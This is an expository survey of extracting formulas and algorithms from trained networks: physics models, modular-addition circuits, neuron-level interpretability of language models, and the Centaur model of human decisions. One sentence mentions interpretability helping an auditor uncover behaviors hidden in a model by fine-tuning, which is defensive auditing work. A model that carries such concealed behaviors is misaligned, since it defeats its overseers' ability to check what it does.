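To test the formula on unfamiliar cases, the researchers removed the densest fifth of the halos, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula from it, which had the same form as before. On the training halos, the network was more accurate, with an error of 0.0634 against 0.0811 for the formula. On the held-out dense halos, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.0892.

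The other case is the Lorenz system, three short equations whose solutions are chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting point soon lead to very different paths. Tan and colleagues converted its three variables into ten measurements, each a random mixture of the three. Their network compressed the ten measurements back to three numbers, predicted how fast those three were changing, and converted the result back to ten. They trained it on the first half of one long path. On the second half of that path, the network's squared error was 8.2, and the formulas extracted from its middle part had an error of 15.7. Both errors are small compared with the data's variance of about 8,600. But over 200 new paths with random starting points, the formulas had a substantially lower error than the network.

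The extracted formulas were not the true Lorenz equations, partly because the network had learned its own coordinates and partly because it had learned the dynamics imperfectly. But they had the right general character, since the researchers allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication, the only operations the Lorenz equations need. The network, like the braking network, was made of flat pieces, which continue in straight lines beyond the training data while the real equations curve. So the formula did better on new paths partly because people had chosen suitable building blocks for it.

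These results are consistent with the finding that the condition for Newton's law made a transformer less accurate. Liu and colleagues compared networks on orbits like those in the training data. On data like their own training data, the dark-matter and Lorenz formulas were also less accurate than their networks, and they were more accurate only under new conditions. The solar-system formula is the exception, since it was more accurate than its network on later years of the same solar system. It was the exact law, so simplifying the network removed errors without removing anything true.

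The short-context transformer received less information than the model it was compared with, and no part of it was replaced with a formula. In the other three studies, a formula replaced part of the network and received the same inputs as that part, so the comparison isolates the effect of the formula.

Finally, those three studies each extracted a formula from a separate part of the network with a single purpose, such as the edge function or the middle part of the Lorenz network. Tan and colleagues warn that without such a design, a network may spread one relationship over many components, each holding a fragment that makes no sense alone. They saw the harm this can do when they replaced layers of a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with formulas. The model became faster, but its predictions of text got worse with each layer they replaced. Most of the loss came from compressing the layers' inputs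 and outputs to a few dozen numbers so that the search could handle them, and little came from the formulas themselves.

The two-position transformer falls between these cases. It has no separate part for computing force, yet a probe can read the force from it almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues suggest applying symbolic regression to such a network but leave that to future work. They also speculate that a network working in Newton's way would generalize better to situations unlike its training data. One could test this directly by extracting a formula from the two-position network and comparing the formula's predictions with the hundred-position network's on orbits much larger than any in the training data. The inverse-square law would still hold for those orbits, while the hundred-position network, which fits ellipses, would have to extrapolate.

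## Modular addition: a small network explained down to its algorithm

Researchers who probed the orbit transformers found the quantities that Newton's or Kepler's theory uses, but not the steps that turn those quantities into a prediction. For a much simpler task, modular addition, researchers have read most of the steps from a network's weights. Modular addition means adding two whole numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number n and keeping the remainder. Clock time works this way with n = 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1.

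A network that has learned modular addition outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number, and this rule is already a compact theory of its predictions. But the rule doesn't show how the network finds the remainder. The network could store a table of answers or use a procedure nobody has thought of. A network trained only on sums can't explain its method in words, and even language models can give a mistaken account of how they add two numbers.

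### Adding with angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, combine information about the two numbers. A layer of 512 neurons processes the result. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and predicts the one with the highest score.

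The network's algorithm is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240 degrees. They add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. Because angles repeat after a full turn, the algorithm doesn't need a separate step to compute a remainder.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, the coordinates of a point on a circle. It adds angles x and y with the standard identities

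cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

The cosines of 210 and 240 degrees are −0.866 and −0.5, and the sines are −0.5 and −0.866. The cosine of the sum is therefore 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the sine is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees.

Each candidate answer then gets a score equal to the cosine of its angular distance from that point. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbors 2 and 4 score 0.866, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. The lead over the neighbors is small, but a second circle, on which each hour is 150 degrees instead of 30, widens it. There 7 and 8 are at 330 and 120 degrees, which again add up to 90 degrees after subtracting a full turn, and 3 is also at 90 degrees. But 2 and 4 are far away and score −0.866. When the scores from both circles are added, 3 gets 2, its neighbors get 0, and the best wrong answers, 1 and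 5, get 1.

With 113 numbers, a single circle always leaves two wrong answers with scores of 0.998, against 1 for the right one. The trained network used five circles, on which each number is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps of 1/113 of a turn. In full, the score of a candidate c is

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

summed over those five values of k, with αₖ the weight of each circle. All five cosines equal 1 at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

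### Removing and replacing parts

With only five adjustable numbers, the formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores, which is evidence of fidelity. To test faithfulness, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network or replaced them with the formula's version, then measured the *loss*, which shows how far the network is from giving the right answer a probability of 1. A perfect network has a loss of 0, and one that gives all 113 answers equal probability has a loss of 4.7.

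| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of those formulas that depend on the sum a + b | 0.00000006 |
| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only ten combinations of neuron activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency | 0.00000012 |
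| Remove only those ten combinations | 5.27 |

The network does worse than guessing if the ten combinations are removed, but slightly better than before if they are kept and everything else is removed. As with the solar-system network, replacing the learned parts with the extracted theory corrected small errors, although here the network was already right on almost every sum.

The same analysis showed when the algorithm appeared. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right and almost all others wrong, and it started to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this sudden late improvement *grokking*. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the network memorized answers for the first 1,400 passes and then gradually built the circles over the next 8,000, while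 its accuracy on new pairs barely changed. That accuracy jumped when training removed the memorized answers. Training removed them because it penalized large weights, and the circles solve the task with smaller weights than a memorized table does.

As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' output contains the sines and cosines of the sum, but not how the neurons produce them. The trigonometric identities require multiplication, but the neurons only add up their inputs and set negative totals to zero.

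### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with n = 59. They called the method described above the Clock and found that some networks used another method, which avoids multiplication and which they called the Pizza.

The Pizza also places both numbers on a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between them. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to work out which line a midpoint is closest to, like finding the slice of pizza it falls in. To treat opposite directions alike, the network needs an absolute value, which is easy to compute with neurons that set negative totals to zero.

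Midpoints near the center cause trouble. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint exactly at the center, though their sums differ. The Pizza's score for c is therefore the Clock's score multiplied by

|cos(πk(a − b)/n)|,

a factor that shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues looked for this factor in a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. Restricted to one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and it failed at the distances between a and b where the factor predicts failure. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula 75%.

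The Clock formula is wrong for this network, but it still fits fairly well, at 75%, because it shares a factor with the right formula. This result is a reason to be wary of good fits.

Zhong and colleagues could switch networks from one method to the other by changing how much of the attention mechanism they left in place. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly passed a strict test for placing the numbers on circles, compared with about 10% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future study.

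### Attempts to unify the explanations

Later work found that Clock and Pizza are more alike than they had seemed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples. They studied all the neurons that share a frequency together, rather than one by one, and looked at the shape their inputs form over all pairs of numbers. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints do. The Clock network was therefore adding positions much as the Pizza network was. The results were nearly the same for both designs across hundreds of other networks. They conclude that a pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

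The correction changes the account of how the network gets from two points to their sum. Nanda and colleagues had relied on a good fit for this step, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* had already identified it as unexplained. All these researchers agree that the networks they analyzed place numbers on several circles and favor the answer that matches the sum on all of them. The removal tests checked that part of the explanation, and it still holds.

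*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method more abstractly, as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. For example, a remainder of 3 on division by 7 allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, a remainder of 10 on division by 13 allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. The numbers 59 and 113 are prime, so they can't be split into smaller factors as 91 can be split into 7 and 13. Instead, each frequency picks out a group of answers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that belongs to every group.

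This version also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the top score, as long as

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, six frequencies are enough for a 10% lead with 90% probability, and the 2023 network used five. For an n ten thousand times as large, thirteen are enough. In experiments with many values of n, the number of frequencies did grow with the logarithm of n. The abstract algorithm covers Clocks, Pizzas and deeper networks, but it does so by leaving out how each of them carries out the steps.

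*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained to multiply with remainders is also doing addition. Earlier researchers had found networks using every frequency at once, which suggested a different and messier method, but they had been looking at the numbers in the wrong order. When n is prime, every number from 1 to n − 1 is the remainder of a power of some fixed number divided by n. For n = 7, the powers of 3 leave remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 and 6 come from the second and third powers, their product comes from the fifth, which gives 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the numbers are arranged by power, the network uses only a few frequencies, as it does for addition. The earlier researchers missed the simple theory because they were describing the network in unsuitable terms, which could happen just as easily with a network whose task nobody understands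 in advance.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

The Clock's 75% fit and the gap in the 2023 explanation both show that explanations need a stricter test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose converting an explanation into a proof that the network gets at least a certain share of all inputs right. Whoever writes the proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation doesn't cover. A good explanation leaves little to assume, so it should allow a short proof with a strong guarantee.

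They tried this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers had attention but no layer of neurons, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as they would give the next lower integer, so nearly all the attention goes to the largest number, which they copy to the output.

Without any explanation, the only proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million sequences. A shorter proof uses the network's structure. For the sequence 7, 12, 40, 9, it checks only sequences made up of the largest number (40), the last number (9) and one of the others. If the network gets all of these right, it provably gets the full sequence right, so the proof only has to cover combinations of three numbers. Even shorter proofs use the explanation itself. Since small numbers receive little attention, a proof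 can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case and assume the worst of them occurs.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% | about 1 billion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| Also treat small numbers together | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |
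| Also simplify the attention pattern and the direct path from input to output | about 2 million | 61.0% | about 8,000 |

The last column shows how many values someone would still have to measure to know the network's behavior completely. Using the structure makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step makes the proof only sixteen times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by twenty-five points. Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies in all, and some of the shortest guaranteed almost no accuracy.

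The guarantee fell because the explanation was not quite true. The main pattern in the attention weights was about 620 times stronger than the next, but the other patterns were not zero. In networks where the main pattern dominated more, proofs of the same length gave stronger guarantees, as expected if the guarantee measures faithfulness. But the relationship was loose, explaining only 41% of the variation even in the clearest case.

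Small errors also build up in the proof. The attention pattern is a product of four tables of weights. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately, the proof had to assume that the four errors combined in the worst way. This made the guarantee worthless, although the real combined error was tiny. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel out, which would make this kind of proof much harder for large models. They suggest giving up certainty and estimating the typical error instead.

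*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) praises the approach for scoring accuracy and simplicity together and for working on mechanistic explanations from any source. The approach sets a high standard, however. Most people would accept "attend to the largest number and copy it" as a complete explanation of these networks, but proofs based on it could certify only about 70% accuracy, even though the networks are almost never wrong.

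### From a network to a program

For some small networks, software can extract the algorithm without human help. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that does this for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers forward as memory. MIPS tries to rewrite that memory as a few whole numbers. If it succeeds, the network can be described as a finite state machine, a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. For instance, a network that checks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s needs only two states. MIPS then uses symbolic regression to turn the table into a formula, which it writes as Python code.

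MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks that a recurrent network can learn. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 by writing programs itself, but it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Neither solved the other 19. When MIPS succeeds, the program it produces can replace the network, and anyone who reads code can check it. But MIPS failed on almost half the tasks, even though the networks were small and the tasks were well defined.

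### How far explanations reach in larger models

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one network doing one task, while a language model does many tasks with the same weights. For years its neurons also seemed to be the wrong thing to study, because many of them responded to unrelated things, like the unit in an image model that responds to both cats and cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the neurons' activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. But this means they study only an approximation of the model.

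In 2026 several groups went back to studying neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They used neurons to trace which parts of a model cause a given behavior.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, went much further and argues that superposition was a misreading. Cammarata, who wrote it, works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to establish the older view. In an early image model, almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary design improvements, with the same model size and training data. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About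 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Much of what looked like a jumble came from a neuron's original job expanding to related patterns. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, so either models and tools have improved enormously or the standard for interpretability has changed. According to the essay, both models and tools are better, but the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on how one counts weak activity and what one regards as a single job.

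*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, gives similar evidence using interventions. It examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" in response to both a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and one about the Gospels (John the evangelist), so two seemingly unrelated activations have the same effect. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact.

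The most direct objection concerns how many neurons a prediction requires. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported that neurons are sparse, meaning that few matter for any one token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) noted that the sparsity figures came from a single model. inneratom-ai tested 23 models to find how many neurons each must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises with model size in the other three families of the same type. These results don't test the 90% estimate, and a single behavior may depend on far fewer neurons than the whole prediction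 does.

The objection still matters for anyone who wants a theory, and it applies to Shone and Dunlap's finding as much as to Cammarata's. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a person would have to combine hundreds of thousands of labels for each token to work out a prediction. The explanation of modular addition is short because 433 neurons reduce to five frequencies and one formula, and none of these studies reports a similar reduction for a whole language model.

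Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, report short formulas of a different kind for large models. They choose ten words or phrases in one prompt and record the model's output for all 1,024 combinations of hidden and visible ones. They then fit a sum of terms to these outputs. Some terms count only when every word in a given group is visible, and others when at least one is. In language models of up to 14 billion weights, the sum of the 100 largest terms matched the outputs with an R² of about 0.997. Each formula applies only to variations on a single prompt, so the next prompt needs a new one. Zhang and colleagues also say that the terms belong to the network as a whole and not to particular neurons, so the formula doesn't describe the steps of the computation.

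Partial explanations can be useful well before a complete one exists. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons chosen by their labels to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviors hidden in a model by fine-tuning.

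Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved in this direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, but over the past year had turned to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Part of the reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The team now puts more effort into finding out what a model was computing when it did something unwanted, which researchers can sometimes do without explaining the rest of the network.

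## Human decisions: using a predictive network to improve a written theory

Physicists could check the orbit networks against Newton's law, but nobody knows the right theory of how people make decisions, though psychologists and economists have written many short ones. Networks trained on large sets of recorded choices often predict better than these theories, but they don't show why people made those choices. Researchers who combine the two want a theory of people, not of the network, so they judge the theory by how accurately it predicts people's choices and use the network to find what the theory is missing.

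One of the most influential short theories is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 for choices between risky options such as lotteries. In the version that Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) test in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise has the value

w(p)v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))v(z₂).

The function v converts money into subjective value, and w converts a probability into the weight it carries in the decision:

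w(p) = δp^γ ÷ (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

With the constants that best fitted their data, δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 10%, and a 95% chance a weight of only 70%. A ticket with a 5% chance of winning 100 francs is therefore worth roughly 10 francs to a typical person, twice its average payout.

### How complete a theory is

A theory's error doesn't show by itself how much the theory is missing, because people who face the same lottery give different answers. Fudenberg and colleagues compare the error with the lowest one that any predictor could achieve from the same inputs. They call the result the theory's *completeness*:

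completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) ÷ (error of the naive rule − error of the best predictor).

Suppose a naive rule has an error of 100, the theory 70 and the best predictor 60. The theory has removed 30 of the 40 points of error that can be removed, so it is 75% complete. If the best predictor had an error of 20, the same theory would be only 37.5% complete, and a better theory would be worth looking for.

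A lookup table provides an estimate of the best predictor's error. For each of 50 lotteries, 179 students in Zurich stated the sure payment they considered equally good, and the table stores the average answer. Because each average is based on nearly 180 answers, no predictor that knows only the prizes and the probability can do much better.

| What the theory predicts | Theory | Naive error | Theory's error | Table's error | Completeness |
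|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a lottery | Expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Value of a lottery | Prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| First move in a new game | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| First move when one move is clearly better against a random opponent | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Last of eight made-up coin flips | Gambler's fallacy | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

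Expected utility is the older theory, in which the value people place on money is not proportional to the amount, but they use the true probabilities. Cognitive hierarchy assumes that people think only a few steps ahead about their opponents. For these games, it always predicted the move with the highest average payoff against an opponent who moves at random. The coin data are 21,975 sequences that people made up while trying to imitate a fair coin. The theory for these data is that people expect heads and tails to even out.

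Prospect theory's error of 67 is close to the lowest possible, though it looks high. The best-fitting v was almost a straight line, so nearly all of the improvement came from the weights on probabilities. The coin theory's error can't fall far, but the theory captures only a seventh of what is predictable. An eight-entry table that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips captured 59%, so a short and much better account of the data existed.

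A completeness score applies only to the inputs and data used to calculate it. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, a separate table for each group had an error of 55.45 on the remaining lotteries, so some of the apparent noise came from differences between people. All their lotteries had two possible outcomes, and prospect theory might do worse on more complicated ones.

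A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore adds a second measure, restrictiveness. Researchers generate artificial datasets and see how closely the theory can fit them, as *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains. If the theory fits artificial data as easily as real data, its success with real people means little. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead scores a theory across the range of values its constants can take, so a theory that fits badly at many of those values loses completeness even if it fits well at the best ones.

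### Loosening a theory until it predicts as well as a network

A lookup table needs many answers to each question, so when every question is different, a trained network can serve as the best available predictor instead. The network may be less accurate than the best possible predictor, which would make theories look more complete than they are.

Peterson and colleagues made this comparison in 2021 with what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. Their public dataset, choices13k, covers about 13,000 pairs of gambles. They trained a series of networks with progressively fewer theoretical constraints. The most constrained network had the form of expected utility and learned only the curve that converts money into value. The next had the form of prospect theory and also learned a curve for probabilities. A less constrained network could value a gamble by any formula, as long as the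 value didn't depend on the other gamble in the pair. The least constrained network received both gambles together and didn't have this restriction.

The least restricted network predicted best, so existing theories had room for improvement. It was also the only network in which the value of one gamble could depend on its alternative, which showed where the theories could improve. In *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths describe the resulting theory, a version of prospect theory in which loss aversion and probability weighting change with the context. It predicted as well as the least restricted network. They add that a theory with the right assumptions should reach this level with less data, since it doesn't have to learn those assumptions.

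The result is only partly readable. A person can draw and understand each curve, but a learned network still determines how much each curve counts for a given pair of gambles. To predict a choice by hand, a person would also need a rule for weighting the curves according to context.

Reichman and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a good predictor may not lead to a readable theory. A shopper might buy a car if it has at least two of the features on a private list, such as electric, white and cheap. That list would be an excellent theory of the shopper. But finding a list that fits a record of past purchases is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case once there are many possible features. If each feature can instead have any decimal weight, standard methods quickly find weights that fit the record and predict future purchases well, but these weights don't reveal the list.

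This argument is about the worst case. A computer can try every list of features when there are only 20 to choose from, because that makes about a million lists. With several hundred features there are far too many lists to try, and researchers need some hint about where the theory goes wrong.

### Separating fixable errors from noise

Researchers have traditionally looked at a theory's largest errors for hints about how to improve it. This works badly in a big dataset, because many of the largest errors come from people who chose carelessly or on a whim. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed a remedy in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) and tried it on moral decisions.

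Their method compares the theory with a network on each choice. For example, the theory might have given a 20% probability to each of two choices a person made. If the network gave the first choice 85%, something in the inputs made it predictable, and a better theory could have predicted it. If the network gave the second choice 25%, it was probably noise, and changing the theory to fit it would be a mistake. The researchers collect the choices that only the network predicted, look for a pattern, add it to the theory and repeat.

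According to *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025), the method did not spread because it needed a large new dataset for every kind of decision and because somebody had to find the pattern by what the paper calls the "method of staring". Language models offered a way to avoid both problems.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a single network meant to predict people's behavior in any experiment that can be described in words. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, including the instructions and everything each participant saw and did. This dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on it by adding 0.15% more weights and training these only to predict the participants'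 responses.

The table gives the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that a model gave to the response the person made, so lower scores are better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.56 to 57%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the 160 experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
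| A choice among three options, after training on a similar task with two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments compared. With three options, the hand-written theory, using constants taken from the two-option task, did barely better than random guessing, which scores 1.10. This result does not fit the argument that theories carry over to new situations better than black boxes do.

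The comparison somewhat favored Centaur, however. Centaur's input includes a participant's earlier choices, so it can adapt to that person when predicting the next one. Binz, Akata and colleagues gave the psychologists' models one set of constants for everybody, whereas psychologists usually fit the constants to each individual.

### From a verbal strategy to a formula

The same paper used Centaur to improve a theory of how people made decisions in an experiment. Participants decided which of two invented products was better. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and the participants knew that the experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The original study had considered three strategies: count the approvals, weight them by the experts' reliability, or follow the most reliable expert who approved only one of the products.

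The researchers first gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in writing, and asked it to explain the choices. It suggested, among other things, a strategy that was new to them, in which a participant picks the product with more approvals and follows the most reliable expert only to break a tie. They wrote this strategy as a formula and measured its fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the predictions improve and rises by 2 for every adjustable constant.

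Next they examined the ten choices where Centaur most outperformed this formula. In all ten, the participant had chosen the product that had fewer approvals but was approved by a more reliable expert. The strict rule about ties was evidently wrong, so they replaced it with a weighted average of the two strategies.

| Stage | AIC |
|---|---|
| The three strategies from the original study | all above 181.7 |
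| DeepSeek-R1's two-step strategy | 181.7 |
| Weighted average, after comparison with Centaur | 71.7 |
| Centaur itself | 72.5 |

The final formula gives weight σ to the expert-following strategy and 1 − σ to counting approvals. The expert-following strategy gives the four experts' approvals 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 points, while counting gives each approval 1 point. Suppose the first and fourth experts approve product A, and all but the first approve product B. Following the experts favors A by 1.125 to 0.875, while counting favors B by 3 to 2. A's overall lead is 0.25σ − (1 − σ), so a participant leans towards A only if σ is above 0.8. This calculation can be done by hand, and on these data the formula predicted choices no worse than a network with 70 billion weights.

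The formula doesn't show how people decide, though. Binz, Akata and colleagues read it as evidence that people combine two simple strategies instead of weighing up all the experts. But averaging the two sets of points gives a third set: 1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ. The formula is therefore also a weighted sum of the four opinions, in which each participant has their own view of how much the weaker experts count. Both descriptions predict exactly the same choices, so these data can't show which one matches how people decide. The researchers also scored the formula on the same participants whose choices had suggested it, and a new group would provide a stricter test.

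### What Centaur's predictions depend on

Scientific regret minimization relies on the network to identify what is predictable, so it matters what information the network uses. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the task description from the record of earlier choices. Centaur beat the psychologists' models even without the task description, and it did poorly on other tasks without the earlier choices. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

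Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur fits people best. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four when they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Liu and Ding infer that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. The false order is weak evidence for this, because Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, and the participants never received that order. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the letters each person had pressed, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the four tasks. It did best with the original text, so its predictions depend at least partly on the task information.

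Some of the strongest evidence for the shortcut comes from Centaur's developers. Centaur predicted choices in the choices13k gambles better than should have been possible from the gambles alone. When the developers withheld the earlier choices, it did no better than the psychologists' models.

The Centaur team's best counterevidence comes from an experiment in which observers predicted moves in simple games. Centaur predicted human players' moves 64% of the time but those of artificial players with matching statistics only 35% of the time. The human observers had also predicted human players better than artificial ones. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have picked up something important about human cognition. The result counts against the idea that any statistical regularity is enough for Centaur to predict well. But it doesn't show that Centaur uses the task,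 since people's sequences of choices may have their own regularities.

Other critics tested whether Centaur behaves like a person when it makes its own choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why a model can predict people's choices well without behaving like them. Suppose one of two options gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through the game these odds swap. People notice after a few tries and switch options. A model that always predicts that a person will repeat their last choice will be right about nearly every choice except the switch, but it will never switch when it plays the game itself.

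When Centaur played, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. In a second task, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur's choices didn't show this pattern. Its developers had reported that it earned and explored about as much as people on the same task. The two groups measured different things, and a model can match people's average exploration without adjusting it to the number of turns left. In a card-sorting test outside the training data, a purpose-built model predicted people better than Centaur did and behaved more like them.

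Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* describes tests of Centaur by cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers' group at the University of Bristol. The model could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, and it would respond in one millisecond when prompted to.

Several critics object that even a perfect imitation would explain nothing. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successful prediction doesn't imply successful explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behavior without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms. This is a fair criticism of the claim that Centaur could become a unified theory of the mind. It applies less to using Centaur to improve other theories, which requires only good predictions of individual choices.

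The shortcut is the more serious problem for that use. If Centaur predicts a choice because the participant has pressed the same key four times in a row, researchers may try to fix a theory of gambling that isn't wrong. The product experiment seems to have avoided this problem, since the final formula matched Centaur without using the order of the choices. The formula's constants were fitted to each participant, and Centaur may have used the earlier choices in much the same way, to estimate how much that person trusts the best expert. Repeating the comparison with the earlier choices hidden would show which of a theory's errors concern the task.

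### Theories written as programs

In the product experiment, researchers had to inspect the choices and work out how to fix the strategy. Binz, Rmus and colleagues automated both steps. Their system starts with one of the three old strategies, written as a few lines of Python. It fits the program to each participant, collects the choices that Centaur predicted clearly better than the program did, and sends them with the code to another language model, Qwen3-32B, which rewrites the program. After five rounds, the programs had an average AIC of 80.7. The best reached 71.7, the same as the formula that people had found with Centaur's help. The standard deviation was 17, so a single run could produce a program that fit much worse than the network.

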